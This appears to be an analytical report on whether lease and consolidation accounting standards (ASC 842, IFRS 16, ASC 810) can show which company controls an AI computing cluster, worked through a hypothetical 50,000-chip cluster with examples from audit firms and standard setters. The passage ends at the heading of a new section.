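# Lease accounting and consolidation rules as tests of who controls an AI computing cluster

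## AI clusters, their owners and the accounting rules that apply

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialized chips that a fast network joins into one machine, in a building with the power and cooling to keep them running. The companies that train and run advanced AI models (labs) often use clusters that belong to others. A lab can be a cluster's only user for years and choose everything that runs on it, while one company holds title to the chips, another maintains them and yet another owns the building. Whenever the lab or its suppliers prepare accounts, accountants have to decide whether the lab is renting the cluster or is in effect its owner. They have two sets of rules for this: lease standards, which cover control over the use of an asset, and consolidation standards, which cover control over another entity. A company that controls another entity must include that entity's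 assets, debts, income and costs in its own accounts.

AI regulators need to know who controls a cluster because a rule about computing power has to bind somebody. A rule that made cloud providers identify their customers, for instance, would need a way of telling provider from customer, which can be hard when four companies share a cluster. Governments that want "sovereign" computing capacity have run into the same difficulty. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes policies that once dealt mainly with where data is stored and now also cover who controls the equipment and who can get access to it. Legal title is a weak guide to control, since the legal owner may be a company with no staff that exists to hold chips and repay a loan. Accountants wrote their rules for investors, but they have spent half a century dealing with contracts designed to let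 one party use an asset while another records it in its accounts.

### The layers of a cluster and who holds them

A cluster has four layers. The bottom layer is the land, the power supply and the building. The second is the chips, their servers and the network that connects them. The third is the operating software, which assigns machines to jobs, detects faults and keeps users' work separate. The top layer is the workload, which is either a training run or a finished model answering its users.

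A different company can hold each layer. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina et al., 2026) describes landlords such as TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which started in cryptocurrency mining and now supply a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no computers. Their tenants bring the servers and processors. Many of these tenants are neoclouds, companies like CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI computing capacity. The neocloud doesn't have to own the chips either. *GPUaaS*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, mentions arrangements in which a financier buys the chips and leases them to an operator that does not want to own hardware that quickly becomes outdated. In a quarterly report dated June 9, 2026, quoted by Hudson Labs, a chip designer disclosed that an investor had taken over agreements to buy racks of AI chips and lease them to a customer. The designer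 agreed to guarantee up to $29 billion of the customer's lease payments over five-year terms.

Who runs the software depends on the kind of service. In what A&O Shearman calls "bare metal" service, the provider sets machines aside for a single customer, which usually installs and runs its own software on them. At the other extreme, the provider manages everything and the customer only uses an application.

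The layers have different owners partly because they age at different speeds. Kohli and colleagues put the life of a data-center building at decades and that of an AI chip at around seven years, or as little as three on a more pessimistic estimate, so a lender may be willing to finance one but not the other. Companies also split ownership for accounting reasons. In the same memorandum, Kohli and colleagues note that off-balance-sheet structures let the largest cloud companies build without raising their reported debt ratios. Deal lawyers already draft agreements with the accounting tests in mind, which matters to anyone who wants to use those tests for another purpose.

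### The example cluster

A hypothetical cluster makes the rules easier to compare. It has 50,000 AI chips, which cost $2 billion including their servers and network, or $40,000 a chip. A financing vehicle, which is a company set up to buy the chips, borrow against them and collect payments for their use, owns them. An operator runs them in a hall that a landlord built for the purpose, and one lab uses all of them.

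The scale is ordinary by current standards. Kohli and colleagues estimate that an empty shell costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt of capacity, and a hall complete with chips and servers costs $21 million to $31 million. The hardware therefore costs roughly $13 million to $17 million per megawatt. At those prices, $2 billion of hardware would fill a hall of very roughly 120 to 150 megawatts, and the shell would cost another $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

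The description leaves out the contracts, which specify whether the operator may move the lab to other machines, how long the lab must keep paying, and who loses money if the chips are worth little at the end. These terms determine the accounting, and changing them can change it completely even if the chips, the hall and the lab's daily work stay the same.

### What accounting standards are for, and who enforces them

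Accounting standards exist so that outsiders can read a company's accounts and compare them with those of other companies. The official US objective is to give investors and creditors information that helps them make decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, is legally responsible for specifying acceptable standards. It has relied on private bodies to set them for nearly its whole existence, according to a 2005 SEC staff report to Congress on off-balance-sheet arrangements. The current body is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), whose standards the SEC (2003) formally recognized as "generally accepted". Companies apply the standards, auditors check the result, and SEC staff review public companies' filings and can demand changes. A privately held lab may file nothing with the SEC, though its lenders and investors will usually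 want audited accounts.

Most large economies outside the United States use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), part of the not-for-profit IFRS Foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions use them, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. National law makes the standards binding and national regulators enforce them; the IASB cannot compel anyone to follow them.

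The US standard for leases is ASC 842, and the international one is IFRS 16. The corresponding standards for consolidation are ASC 810 and IFRS 10.

### Four possible results

An accountant applying these rules to the lab's use of the cluster can arrive at four results: a service, an operating lease, a finance lease, or consolidation of the vehicle. Suppose the lab pays $400 million at the end of each year for four years for the use of the chips alone, the right discount rate is 8%, and the vehicle borrowed $1.6 billion of the $2 billion it spent. The lab's accounts would then look like this.

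| Result | Lab's balance sheet at the start | Lab's cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Nothing | $400 million of ordinary running costs |
| Operating lease (US rules only) | A right to use the chips, and a matching liability, of about $1.32 billion | $400 million as a single lease cost |
| Finance lease | The same $1.32 billion on each side | About $437 million: $331 million of depreciation and $106 million of interest |
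| Consolidation | The chips at $2 billion and the vehicle's loans of $1.6 billion | Depreciation on the chips and interest on the vehicle's loans |

The lab pays the same amount of cash in the first three rows. Under a finance lease, the yearly cost falls as the lab pays down the liability, reaching about $361 million in the fourth year, but the four-year total is still $1.6 billion. IFRS 16 has no operating leases for customers. A customer accounts for every lease much as a US company accounts for a finance lease, except for leases of 12 months or less and leases of low-value items such as personal computers. If the lab consolidates the vehicle, its accounts leave out the lease between them because they treat the two as a single entity.

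Accountants can classify a contract as a service, an operating lease or a finance lease. Under the US standard, as quoted in BDO's *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842* (2021), a contract contains a lease if it conveys "the right to control the use" of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. The customer has that right if it gets substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and directs its use. Consolidation depends on control of a company, traditionally shown by a majority of the votes.

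The two kinds of control can easily belong to different parties. The lab may run whatever it likes on the chips for four years but have no say in whether the vehicle refinances its loans or sells the chips in the fifth year. The lab then has a lease but does not consolidate the vehicle. A fund that controls the vehicle has the chips in its accounts but cannot choose which jobs run on them. A regulator might care about either kind of control, because the lab decides what model the cluster trains this year and the fund decides who gets the chips next.

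The SEC staff said that perhaps the most pervasive question about balance sheets is whether a company should report what it controls or what exposes it to gains and losses. The answers are the same in simple cases, but they differ when, for example, a chip designer guarantees the payments on a cluster that it never uses or runs. US rules generally follow control, and the staff linked that choice to a "stewardship" view of accounts, in which the reader wants to know what managers can do with the resources they control. This is close to what a regulator of computing power would want to know. Exposure to losses is a much weaker sign of who can run a model, and the rules for financing vehicles have relied on it heavily.

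### How the rules reached their present form

Under FAS 13, the older US lease standard issued in 1976, a customer treated a lease as a purchase on credit if the lease transferred ownership by the end of its term, let the customer buy the asset at a bargain price, ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or required payments with a present value of at least 90% of the asset's fair value. Every other lease was an operating lease, which appeared only in the notes to the accounts. If the chips in the example have a useful life of six years, a four-year lease covers 67% of that life, and payments with a present value of $1.32 billion are 66% of the chips' cost, both below the thresholds. With no transfer of ownership and no bargain option, the lab would have shown no asset and no debt on its balance sheet.

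A lease at 89% of fair value and one at 90% are nearly the same deal, as the SEC staff pointed out, but only the second went on the balance sheet. Companies structured their leases to get the treatment they preferred, with so much help from banks, lawyers and accountants that the staff described lease structuring as an industry in its own right. In a sample of 200 companies, the staff found about $206 billion of future payments under operating leases, against $16 billion under leases recorded on the balance sheet. Extrapolating to all active US public companies gave about $1.25 trillion of unrecorded commitments, undiscounted. The older international standard, IAS 17, divided leases in a similar way. The IASB (2016) reported an estimate of $3.3 trillion in lease commitments across listed companies using either set of rules, with more than 85% of it off the balance sheet.

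The scandal over consolidation involved Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in late 2001. Enron did much of its borrowing through special purpose entities, companies that a sponsor creates for one task and whose activities it fixes in advance by contract. Under the rules of the time, consolidation depended mainly on votes. If an outside investor put in about 3% of the entity's assets and held the votes, the sponsor could usually leave the entity out of its accounts, even though the contracts left nothing of substance to vote on. Enron reported $10.2 billion of debt for 2000, but would have reported $22.1 billion without its structuring techniques, according to the bankruptcy examiner cited by the SEC staff.

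The FASB responded in January 2003 with an interpretation known as FIN 46. IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules* (2003) reports that the board renamed these companies variable interest entities (VIEs). The party with most of a VIE's risks and rewards had to consolidate it, regardless of who held the votes. The current version in ASC 810 also requires that party to have power over the VIE's most important activities. A vehicle that buys chips, leases them out on fixed terms and passes the money to its lenders is the kind of entity the FASB had in mind. Companies also put data centers into separate entities, as Meta did with the joint venture behind its Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

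An accountant's conclusion about who controls a cluster can depend on whether they read the contracts separately or together. In Enron's "prepay" transactions, three parties signed contracts to deliver commodities. Each contract looked like an ordinary trade, but together they cancelled out all the price risk and amounted to a loan from a bank. The same problem arises when a lab signs a service agreement with an operator that leases chips from a vehicle whose loans the lab guarantees.

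The two boards rewrote the lease rules together, and both published new standards in 2016. The IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016) explains that a customer now records an asset and a liability for nearly every lease, while the accounting for services is unchanged. Under the old rules, an operating lease and a service contract looked much alike in a customer's accounts, so confusing them made little difference. Now the same four years of payments put $1.32 billion on the lab's balance sheet if the contract gives the lab control over the use of particular machines, and nothing if it doesn't. According to BDO, deciding whether a contract is a lease has become more important because of this effect on the customer's balance sheet.

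The decision takes judgment, and companies in the same business can report similar costs differently. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) found that PayPal included data centers among its leases, while its competitor Block reported the cost of third-party data centers as a product development expense. Differences between their contracts may well justify the different reporting, but a reader would have trouble determining that from the two annual reports.

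Neither board plans major changes to these rules soon. In the IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* (2026), all 12 members agreed that the standard works as intended, and the board plans only narrow changes, mostly to cut costs. In the United States, the FASB added a research project in April 2026. Deloitte's *FASB Adds New Research Project to Its Agenda* (2026) describes it as covering trends in data infrastructure investment and non-traditional lending. According to CFO Dive, the project includes data centers, their financing and the related contracts, and may lead the board to propose improvements to the standards.

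## Is there an identified asset? Specified machines and the supplier's right to substitute

To decide whether a contract contains a lease, an accountant first looks for an identified asset, meaning a particular asset rather than any of its kind. The lab in the example might have a right to 50,000 chips in named racks, or to any 50,000 chips the operator chooses that day. According to Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset*, part of the firm's guide to ASC 842, the FASB reasoned that customers must know which asset they are agreeing to control. The board chose not to extend the rule to any asset that meets a given specification, because customers in such contracts rarely control an asset and would have to do the analysis just to confirm that they don't.

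The US and international rules on this point are nearly identical. The US paragraph numbers below all begin with ASC 842-10. The international ones come from Appendix B of IFRS 16, which the IFRS Foundation says has the same authority as the rest of the standard.

| Rule | ASC 842-10 | IFRS 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A contract can specify an asset explicitly or implicitly | 15-9 | B13 |
| Part of an asset qualifies if it is physically distinct or amounts to substantially all of the capacity | 15-16 | B20 |
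| A supplier's substitution right is substantive only if the supplier can exercise it in practice and would gain by doing so | 15-10 | B14 |
| The parties judge the right at the start of the contract and ignore unlikely events | 15-11 | B16 |
| Substitution usually costs more when the asset is not at the supplier's premises | 15-12 | B17 |
| A right that begins only on some date or event does not count | 15-13 | B15 |
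| Swaps for repairs or upgrades do not count | 15-14 | B18 |
| A customer that cannot readily tell must presume the right is not substantive | 15-15 | B19 |
| Criteria for treating assets separately or as one | 15-28 | B12, B32 |

### Specified machines

A contract that gives the customer Server ABC123 specifies the asset explicitly. A contract for any server with certain features may still specify one implicitly, if the supplier needs a particular machine from the start to fulfil the contract. The accountant need not know which machine that will be. Deloitte describes a health care provider that stores sensitive records in a server farm. The contract names no site, but only one of the supplier's farms meets the security terms, so the contract implicitly specifies that farm.

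Another audit firm, EY (2024), applies the same reasoning to a company that sells power from the only plant it owns, because such a company is unlikely to have the money to find replacement power. The financing vehicle in the example is in much the same position. It owns only its 50,000 chips, so a contract with the vehicle must concern those chips even if the contract lists no serial numbers. If the supplier is instead an operator that runs twenty sites, it is unclear whether the contract concerns specific chips.

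### Dedicated strands and shares of capacity

Both standards use a fibre-optic cable to show how they treat part of an asset. In the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples*, the cable runs from Hong Kong to Tokyo. One customer signs a 15-year contract for three specified strands, connects its own equipment at each end and decides what data they carry. The supplier may move the customer to other strands only for repairs, maintenance or malfunction. The strands are physically distinct, and the customer leases them.

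A second customer also signs for 15 years, for capacity equal to three of the cable's 15 strands. Here the supplier runs the equipment and chooses which strands carry the traffic, so the customer has no identified asset and has bought a service. Deloitte reports that the FASB thought a customer with a share of this kind is unlikely to control it, because people usually make decisions about the whole asset at once.

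A share of an asset's capacity qualifies as an identified asset if it is substantially all of that capacity. ASC 842 gives no figure, but Deloitte generally uses 90%, taken from the lease classification rules, and EY points to the same number. BDO treats the whole cable as an identified asset when a customer has 95% of its capacity. In Deloitte's *4.2 Identify the Separate Lease Components*, a tenant with 80% of a building does not have substantially all of it.

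A whole server reserved for one customer is like a dedicated fiber strand, while a slice of a server that the provider's software divides among several customers is like a share of bandwidth. A row of racks that serves only the lab is probably physically distinct too, since EY accepts a dedicated production line inside a contract manufacturer's factory. Labs on "bare metal" contracts will therefore usually meet this requirement, and the result will depend on whether the supplier can move them to other machines.

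### When a right to substitute is substantive

A machine listed by serial number in the contract is still not an identified asset if the supplier has a substantive right to replace it throughout the period of use. The right is substantive only if the supplier has the practical ability to provide another machine and would benefit economically from doing so. A supplier that meets both conditions can move machines between customers as it likes, so the boards concluded that the supplier controls their use.

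The supplier lacks the practical ability to substitute machines if the customer can refuse, so a clause requiring the lab's consent before any move makes the substitution right non-substantive. The supplier must also have replacements available or be able to get them within a reasonable time. Deloitte gives the example of a supplier that would take several months to build another customized copier, which is too long. An operator that would have to order replacement chips and wait months for delivery seems to lack the practical ability for the same reason.

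Under the economic condition, the supplier must expect to gain more from the switch than it costs. Deloitte includes in those costs removing the old equipment, transporting, installing, configuring and testing the new equipment, and the customer's losses while it waits. In one of the IFRS Foundation's examples, an airline may swap an aircraft at any time, but refitting another to the customer's specifications would cost a significant amount, so its right to substitute does not meet the condition. The previous US rules had no such condition, and Deloitte expected more contracts to count as leases because of the change.

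Replacing servers for repairs does not stop them from being identified assets, even if the operator of a large cluster replaces failed servers every day. Nor does a right to install a newer version of the chips. But a right to swap machines for other reasons can be substantive. BDO describes a supplier of chemotherapy machines that collects each machine for recalibration after ten treatments and leaves another in its place. The supplier may also exchange machines whenever that suits it, and regularly does so to save on transport. BDO finds that right substantive, even though the machines are on the customer's premises. An operator that rotates healthy servers for its own convenience could similarly argue that its right is substantive.

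When the contract begins, both parties judge whether the supplier's right to substitute is substantive, leaving out events that are not likely at that point. The standards' examples of such events include a future customer paying above the market rate, technology that is not yet substantially developed, and a large unexpected change in market prices. An operator therefore cannot argue that its right is substantive because chip rents might double and make it worth moving the lab to other machines. According to BDO, the parties revisit this judgment only if the terms of the contract change.

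A customer often cannot do this calculation, because it does not know how many spare machines the supplier has or what a move would cost. It must then presume that the right to substitute is not substantive. In BDO's example, a hosting company runs a bank's software on dedicated servers and may move it to others without asking, as long as service continues. Because the hosting company often makes such moves and gains from them, it concludes that the contract has no identified asset and is not a lease. The bank can see none of this and has to treat each server as an identified asset, so it may report a lease that its supplier does not, even though neither has made a mistake. This mismatch is a serious drawback for anyone using company accounts to trace who holds computing power, since the supplier has the better information but may show no lease.

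### The 2023 decision on bus batteries

The IFRS Interpretations Committee answers questions about how to apply the international standards. Its *Compilation of Agenda Decisions* (2023) includes a case closely relevant to AI hardware, about a ten-year contract for 100 similar batteries, each for use in an electric bus. In the case described, the supplier could replace any battery throughout the contract, but would have to compensate the customer for lost revenue and costs. At the start, the supplier expected no gain from replacing a battery less than three years old, though it could gain from replacing an older one.

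The committee tested each battery separately, because the customer could use one in a bus without the other 99. It found that the supplier's right to substitute was not substantive, because the supplier would not benefit from using it for at least the first three years and so did not have an economically useful right throughout the period. The committee noted that "throughout" does not mean at every moment, since a supplier with no replacement in stock can still qualify if it can find one in a reasonable time. But three years out of ten was clearly too long a gap. Each battery was therefore an identified asset, and the committee said that the rules "set a high hurdle" for a customer that wants to conclude otherwise.

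Such a decision cannot change IFRS 16, but companies that use the standard must follow the committee's explanation of it. EY (2023) reports that no member of the IASB objected to publication. The decision does not bind companies that report under US rules, although the wording it interprets is almost the same.

Chips, like batteries, may become worth swapping only as they age. An operator might have no reason to replace a lab's new chips in the first year, but a good reason in the third, when it wants to gather older machines for cheaper work. Under the committee's reasoning, the operator's right to substitute would not count, and the chips would be identified assets from the first day.

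The US position is less settled where the contract limits the supplier's right to substitute to certain years. Deloitte considers a ten-year contract in which the supplier may substitute only in the first two years, or only in the last two. It accepts either disregarding the right, so that the lease can run for all ten years, or treating the lease as covering only the eight years in which the supplier can't substitute. An operator and a lab could therefore sign identical four-year contracts with such a clause and report leases of different lengths, both acceptable under US rules.

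### Chip, server, cluster or campus

Unlike the bus case, a cluster is not easy to divide into units. Under IFRS 16, an accountant must test whether each potential lease component is separate. An asset is separate if the customer can benefit from it alone or with other readily available resources, and if it is neither highly dependent on nor highly interrelated with the other assets in the contract. ASC 842 uses the same two criteria.

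A single chip is probably too small to be the identified asset. An IFRS Foundation example about storage modules inside servers concerns the exemption for low-value assets but relies on the same idea of interrelated parts. Nobody would lease the modules without the servers, so the modules are not treated as separate assets, and the same reasoning applies to a chip mounted in a server. A server is a more plausible unit, since many providers rent out single servers and BDO tests each server in its hosting example. A rack rarely needs separate analysis unless the supplier sells it as one system, with its servers wired to work together.

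The harder choice is between the server and the whole cluster. In an example from Deloitte, a landscaping company leases a dump truck, a mower and a skid loader, which are separate components partly because they do not combine into a larger, more efficient machine. Servers in a training cluster do combine in this way, since they exchange results continually. The FASB also mentioned data centers as a single solution made up of many assets. But IFRS 16 suggests that assets are probably separate if the customer could decline one without much effect on the rest. With eight chips to a server, the example cluster has 6,250 servers, and losing one would hardly affect the lab.

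None of the examples in IFRS 16 settles whether the unit should be the whole cluster or the server. The cluster seems better when the lab has contracted for a connected machine to train large models, and the server seems better when the lab runs many independent copies of a finished model, each on one or a few servers. The unit would then depend partly on the workload, which is awkward because a lab can switch a cluster from training to running finished models, or back, within a day.

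The building is usually a separate asset from the chips, since landlords rent out powered shells without them. Each hall on a campus is normally a separate asset if it has its own power and cooling and can operate without the others. US rules also require companies to separate land from buildings unless this would make no significant difference. Deloitte considers a tenant with at least 90% of a building's capacity to control the land under it too.

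The choice of unit matters because the operator's right to substitute can be substantive for a single server but not for the whole cluster. Suppose the operator has 500 spare servers and may move the lab's work at will. It can replace any one server within minutes and may profit from doing so, but it can't replace the cluster because it has nowhere else to run the work. The contract may therefore have no identified asset if the test applies to each server, but it almost certainly has one if the test treats the cluster as a single machine. A lab that wants to keep the contract off its balance sheet has a reason to prefer the smaller unit.

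### Three versions of the example cluster

Some assumed figures illustrate the economic condition. The lab pays $400 million a year, or about $0.91 per chip per hour and $1.1 million a day for the cluster. Assume that this rate is also the market rent and fairly measures what the lab loses when its chips are idle.

| Version | What the operator moves | Cost of the move | Operator's gain | Identified asset? |
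|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud with 500,000 chips in ten regions | Work on one server | $10 | $175 | No |
| 50,000 of 60,000 chips on one site, spare chips scattered | Work on 1,250 servers | $150,000 | $6.7 million | Probably not |
| The same site, spare chips already together | Work on 1,250 servers | $150,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| The whole of a purpose-built hall | The whole workload | $53 million | $32 million | Yes |

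In the shared cloud, the lab answers users' requests on whichever servers the provider assigns. Moving the work off one server costs the provider $10, of which about $2 is lost use while the server sits idle for 15 minutes and the rest is data transfer and overheads. Clearing the server completes a block of servers that another customer wants, so the provider earns a day's rent it would otherwise have missed. The provider does this constantly, so the gain is likely from the start of the contract. The result matches an IFRS 16 example in which a railway sells only freight capacity, carrying a customer's goods in any suitable cars from a large pool.

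The calculation would change if the cluster were used for a training run. If removing one server halted all 50,000 chips for 15 minutes, the move would cost about $11,400 for the same $175 gain. The provider's right to move that server would then have no economic value, even though the contract and the machines were the same. The parties have to judge this by the use they consider likely when they sign, so a lab's plans for the cluster can affect whether it has a lease.

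All the machines on the 60,000-chip site are identical, so substitution is easy, but the operator often has little to gain from it. If the 10,000 spare chips already sit together, the operator can rent them to another customer and gains almost nothing by moving the lab. If they are scattered, a large new customer can't use them until the operator gathers them into one block. A two-hour halt to the lab's training run costs about $91,000, and configuration and testing bring the total to $150,000, but one extra month's rent on the spare chips is worth $6.7 million. The operator's right to substitute is then probably substantive for each server, provided that the operator expects such gaps to recur throughout the contract, perhaps because its other customers sign for only a few months at a time.

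The result here also depends on the unit assessed. Any other set of 50,000 chips from the 60,000 on the site would include at least 40,000 that the lab already has, so the operator can't replace the cluster as a whole. If the operator runs all 60,000 chips as a common pool and spreads every customer's work across them, the lab has no distinct machines and only 83% of the capacity. That is below the usual 90% threshold, so there is no identified asset. If the site had 55,000 chips, the lab's share would be 91% and the entire pool would be an identified asset, even though the lab's daily work would be the same.

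The purpose-built hall is the easiest of the three cases, because the lab uses all of it and the owner has no other. PwC, another audit firm, says that substitution rights do not exist where a contract implicitly specifies an asset because the supplier has no alternative. Even if the operator had a second, empty cluster, moving the lab there might cost $33 million for 30 days of stopped work and another $20 million for installation and testing. A new customer could take the empty cluster, so the operator would gain from the move only if somebody paid extra for this particular hall. A 2% premium would bring in $32 million over four years, but the operator could count it only if such a customer was likely when the lab signed.

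### A substitution clause that nobody uses

Many contracts contain a right to substitute that the supplier never exercises. Deloitte recounts that while the boards were drafting the new standards, people warned them that companies could insert such clauses to keep leases off the balance sheet. The boards added guidance on when a right is substantive, in order to discourage clauses that change only the accounting.

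A substitution clause should therefore count for little by itself, but a supplier that never used the clause may still have had a substantive right. The parties judge the right by what they expect at the start of the contract, and BDO's examples rely on the supplier's past experience and how it runs its business. A cloud provider that moves thousands of customers a year may have a substantive right to move a particular lab, even if it never does. An operator that has the same clause in all its contracts but has never moved anyone would struggle to show that it expected to gain from doing so.

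Conversely, a supplier may exercise a right to substitute that the parties had dismissed. Deloitte accepts two treatments. The parties can end the old lease and reassess the arrangement, which may produce a gain or loss, or they can treat the swap as a change with no accounting effect. Deloitte expects the second treatment where the new asset is similar and the other terms stay the same. Moving the lab from one rack to an identical one on the same terms would then not affect its accounts.

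Unused rights arguably deserve more weight. A lab that knows the operator can move it may agree to a higher price to avoid the disruption, so the operator benefits from the right without exercising it. An accountant would reply that the threat is not credible if carrying it out would cost the operator more than it gained. That is reasonable for a commercial landlord, but less so for an operator that would accept a loss to clear a hall, for instance because its government wanted the machines for something else. An accountant applying the economic condition would still disregard that operator's power to take the machines away.

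## Who directs the use of the machines and takes the benefits

A contract for particular machines is a lease only if the lab also has the right to direct their use and to receive substantially all the economic benefits from it. Older US rules sometimes required only the benefits. BDO explains that a customer taking nearly all of a plant's output could have a lease just because the price was neither fixed per unit nor equal to the market price on delivery. The FASB dropped that rule so that control would require both power and benefits in its lease standard, as it does in its revenue and consolidation standards.

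According to Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset*, the change mostly affected contracts to buy a plant's electricity or a factory's products. AI contracts are now moving toward that form. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) describes a shift to capacity reservations and "compute offtake agreements". In the energy industry, an offtaker is a customer that commits in advance to buy a plant's output. A lab could buy all of a cluster's output under such an agreement without leasing the cluster.

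### Substantially all the benefits

A customer usually meets the benefits condition by having exclusive use of the asset, even if it leaves the asset idle to keep others out. The benefits also include by-products and anything else from the asset's use that somebody could sell. Tax credits and other rewards of ownership don't count. The usual 90% threshold applies here. In one of Deloitte's examples, a customer buys all the electricity from a solar farm at $40 a unit, but the supplier keeps the renewable energy credits or sells them to others. With the credits, the price would have been $50, so the customer gets only 80% of the value and has no lease.

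Use of the example cluster is worth $400 million a year. If the operator may sell time on idle chips to other customers and keep the money, the lab fails the condition once the operator's share is likely to exceed $40 million. But the operator could charge the lab a fifth of its earnings from the cluster without affecting the result, because those earnings count as the lab's benefits even though it pays some of them to the operator as rent.

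Accountants disagree about contracts in which the customer's share changes over time. If the whole cluster counts as one asset, and the lab takes all of it for two years and half of it for two more, the lab gets an average of 75% of the benefits over the four years. On one view, that average means the lab has no lease. On another view that Deloitte describes, the contract contains a lease for the first two years. Deloitte points out that averaging lets companies avoid a lease by adding a period of low use at the end, but accepts that the alternative could break a contract into many short leases.

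It is also unsettled whether data about an asset's use counts as a benefit. Cluster operators collect a lot of this data, including records of faults, temperatures and how busy each chip is. Deloitte suggests asking whether the supplier could sell the data. If the supplier could only use it to cut its own costs, it may not count. For the example cluster, the data would have to be worth well over $40 million a year to change the result.

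Fixing the price of an asset's output does not by itself give a customer a right to that output. In a 2021 decision, the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered an electricity retailer that agreed to swap the market price of a wind farm's power for a fixed price over 20 years. The retailer also received the farm's renewable energy credits, but it bought its electricity from the grid. The committee concluded that the retailer had no lease because it had no right to the wind farm's electricity. By the same reasoning, even a large hedge on the price of chip time does not give a company a lease of the chips.

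### The decisions that count

A customer directs the use of an asset if it can decide, during the contract, how to use the asset and for what purpose. Both standards list the same four kinds of decision, which are easy to apply to a cluster.

| Decision | Example in the standards | On an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| What output | Whether to transport or store goods in a shipping container | Whether to train a model or run a finished one, and which model |
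| When | When to run a power plant | When each job starts and which jobs go first |
| Where | Where to send a ship | Which site or machines do the work, if the contract leaves a choice |
| Whether and how much | Whether a power plant produces energy, and how much | Whether to leave chips idle, and how many to give each job |

These decisions count only if they affect the economic benefits from the asset. An accountant also ignores most decisions that the parties made before the period of use. A customer that specifies the output in the contract and can't change it later has no more control over the asset than an ordinary buyer of goods.

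Running or maintaining an asset does not by itself give control, because the value of that work depends on how the customer decides to use the asset. The FASB compared the customer's decisions to those that a company's board of directors makes and other people carry out. In an example from Deloitte, a politician has exclusive use of a limousine for four years. The limousine company employs the driver, who plans the routes, but the contract is still a lease of the car because the politician decides when and where it goes. BDO reaches the same result for an offshore drilling rig that the supplier's crew operates, since the oil company tells the crew where to drill, how deep and for how long.

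The customer does not need physical access either. Deloitte describes a refrigerated storage unit that only the supplier's employees may enter. They move the goods in and out whenever the customer asks, and the customer has a lease. A lab can likewise lease a cluster that its engineers have never visited.

### When the use is fixed in advance

Sometimes the contract or the nature of the asset settles all of these decisions in advance. The customer then directs the use if it operates the asset and the supplier can't change the operating instructions, or if it designed the asset in a way that fixed how it would be used.

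The IFRS Foundation illustrates the operating condition with two examples. In the first, a customer hires a named truck for a week to carry specified cargo from New York to San Francisco, with pick-up and delivery times already agreed. The customer drives the truck, so it has a lease. In the second, a customer's cargo fills a named ship from Rotterdam to Sydney, also on agreed dates, but the owner sails the ship, so the contract is for a service. Deloitte adds that the ship's customer would have a lease if it could dismiss the owner as operator at any time without giving a reason, because it could then choose who runs the ship and how.

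This fallback applies only when all the relevant decisions are fixed. In January 2020 the committee considered a five-year contract for a ship that the supplier operated. The contract fixed many decisions about the ship's use but left the rest to the customer. Because those remaining decisions affected the benefits from using the ship, the committee concluded that the customer directed its use and therefore had a lease. Many restrictions therefore don't turn a lease into a service if the customer still makes the remaining decisions.

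### Three contracts for electricity

The standards include three examples in which a customer buys all the electricity from a named plant. In each, the supplier owns and operates the plant and can't deliver the electricity from another plant. The IFRS Foundation's version follows.

- **A solar farm designed by the customer.** A utility agrees to buy the output of a new solar farm for 20 years. Before construction, it hired experts to help choose the location and engineer the equipment. The supplier builds the farm to those specifications and receives tax credits, while the utility receives the renewable energy credits. Nobody decides when or how much the farm produces, because the design has settled that. The utility has a lease because it controlled the design.
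- **A power plant with a fixed schedule.** The contract runs for three years and sets the quantity and timing of the power, which the parties can't change except in extraordinary circumstances such as emergencies. The supplier designed the plant years earlier. The customer takes all the power but neither operates the plant nor designed it, so it has bought a service.
- **A power plant that runs on the customer's orders.** For ten years, the customer tells the supplier how much power to deliver and when. The supplier can't use the plant for anyone else, and the plant stands idle when the customer wants no power. The customer has a lease, even though the supplier runs the plant every day.

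The last two contracts could cover the same plant and the same amount of electricity, but only one lets the customer change its plans during the contract. A lab that commits to one fixed program for the whole contract therefore has a weaker case that its contract is a lease than a lab that can send whatever jobs it likes, even if both end up running the same jobs.

Whether the solar example contains a lease depends on how much of the design the customer controlled. In BDO's variant, the supplier designed the farm, and there is no lease. In practice both parties may contribute to the design, and Deloitte looks for the choices that most affect the benefits, such as the exact site, the make of the equipment and its layout. It also asks whether the customer did nothing more than request bids.

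### Two contracts for servers

The standards' two examples on network services are the closest they come to AI computing. In both, the servers are at the customer's premises.

In the first example, a telecommunications company provides network services of an agreed quality for two years. The supplier installs and configures the servers, determines how fast and how well they carry data, and can reconfigure or replace them when needed to maintain that quality. The customer chose the level of service before the contract began and can't change it without an amendment. The customer produces the data that the network carries, but this doesn't affect how the supplier configures the network. The supplier could also use the servers for another purpose. The customer has therefore bought a service, whether or not the servers are identified assets.

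In the second, an information technology company supplies one identified server for three years. It installs the server as the customer instructs, repairs it, and replaces it only if it malfunctions. The customer decides how to fit the server into its operations and which data to store on it, and can change those decisions at any time, so the customer leases the server.

Some companies asked Deloitte why choosing which data to send, and when, doesn't give a customer control of servers, even though choosing how much power to take gives it control of a power plant. Deloitte answered that the accountant must examine each server separately. Any of the supplier's servers can store or transport data, and the supplier decides which of them to use for each request, so the customer controls how it uses the network but not what a particular server does.

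Deloitte applies the same reasoning to a contractor that uses an excavator, a crane and a skid loader for a homebuilder. The homebuilder sets a project each week, and the contractor chooses which machines to use and how, so there is no lease. But if a power plant's turbines were built to work as a single asset, Deloitte would not examine each one separately. It is uncertain whether the unit in a computing cluster is a server or the whole cluster, and the choice also affects who is judged to direct the use. A supplier that assigns work among separate servers is like the contractor, while one that runs a single large machine on the lab's orders is like the power plant's owner.

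### Five ways to buy AI computing

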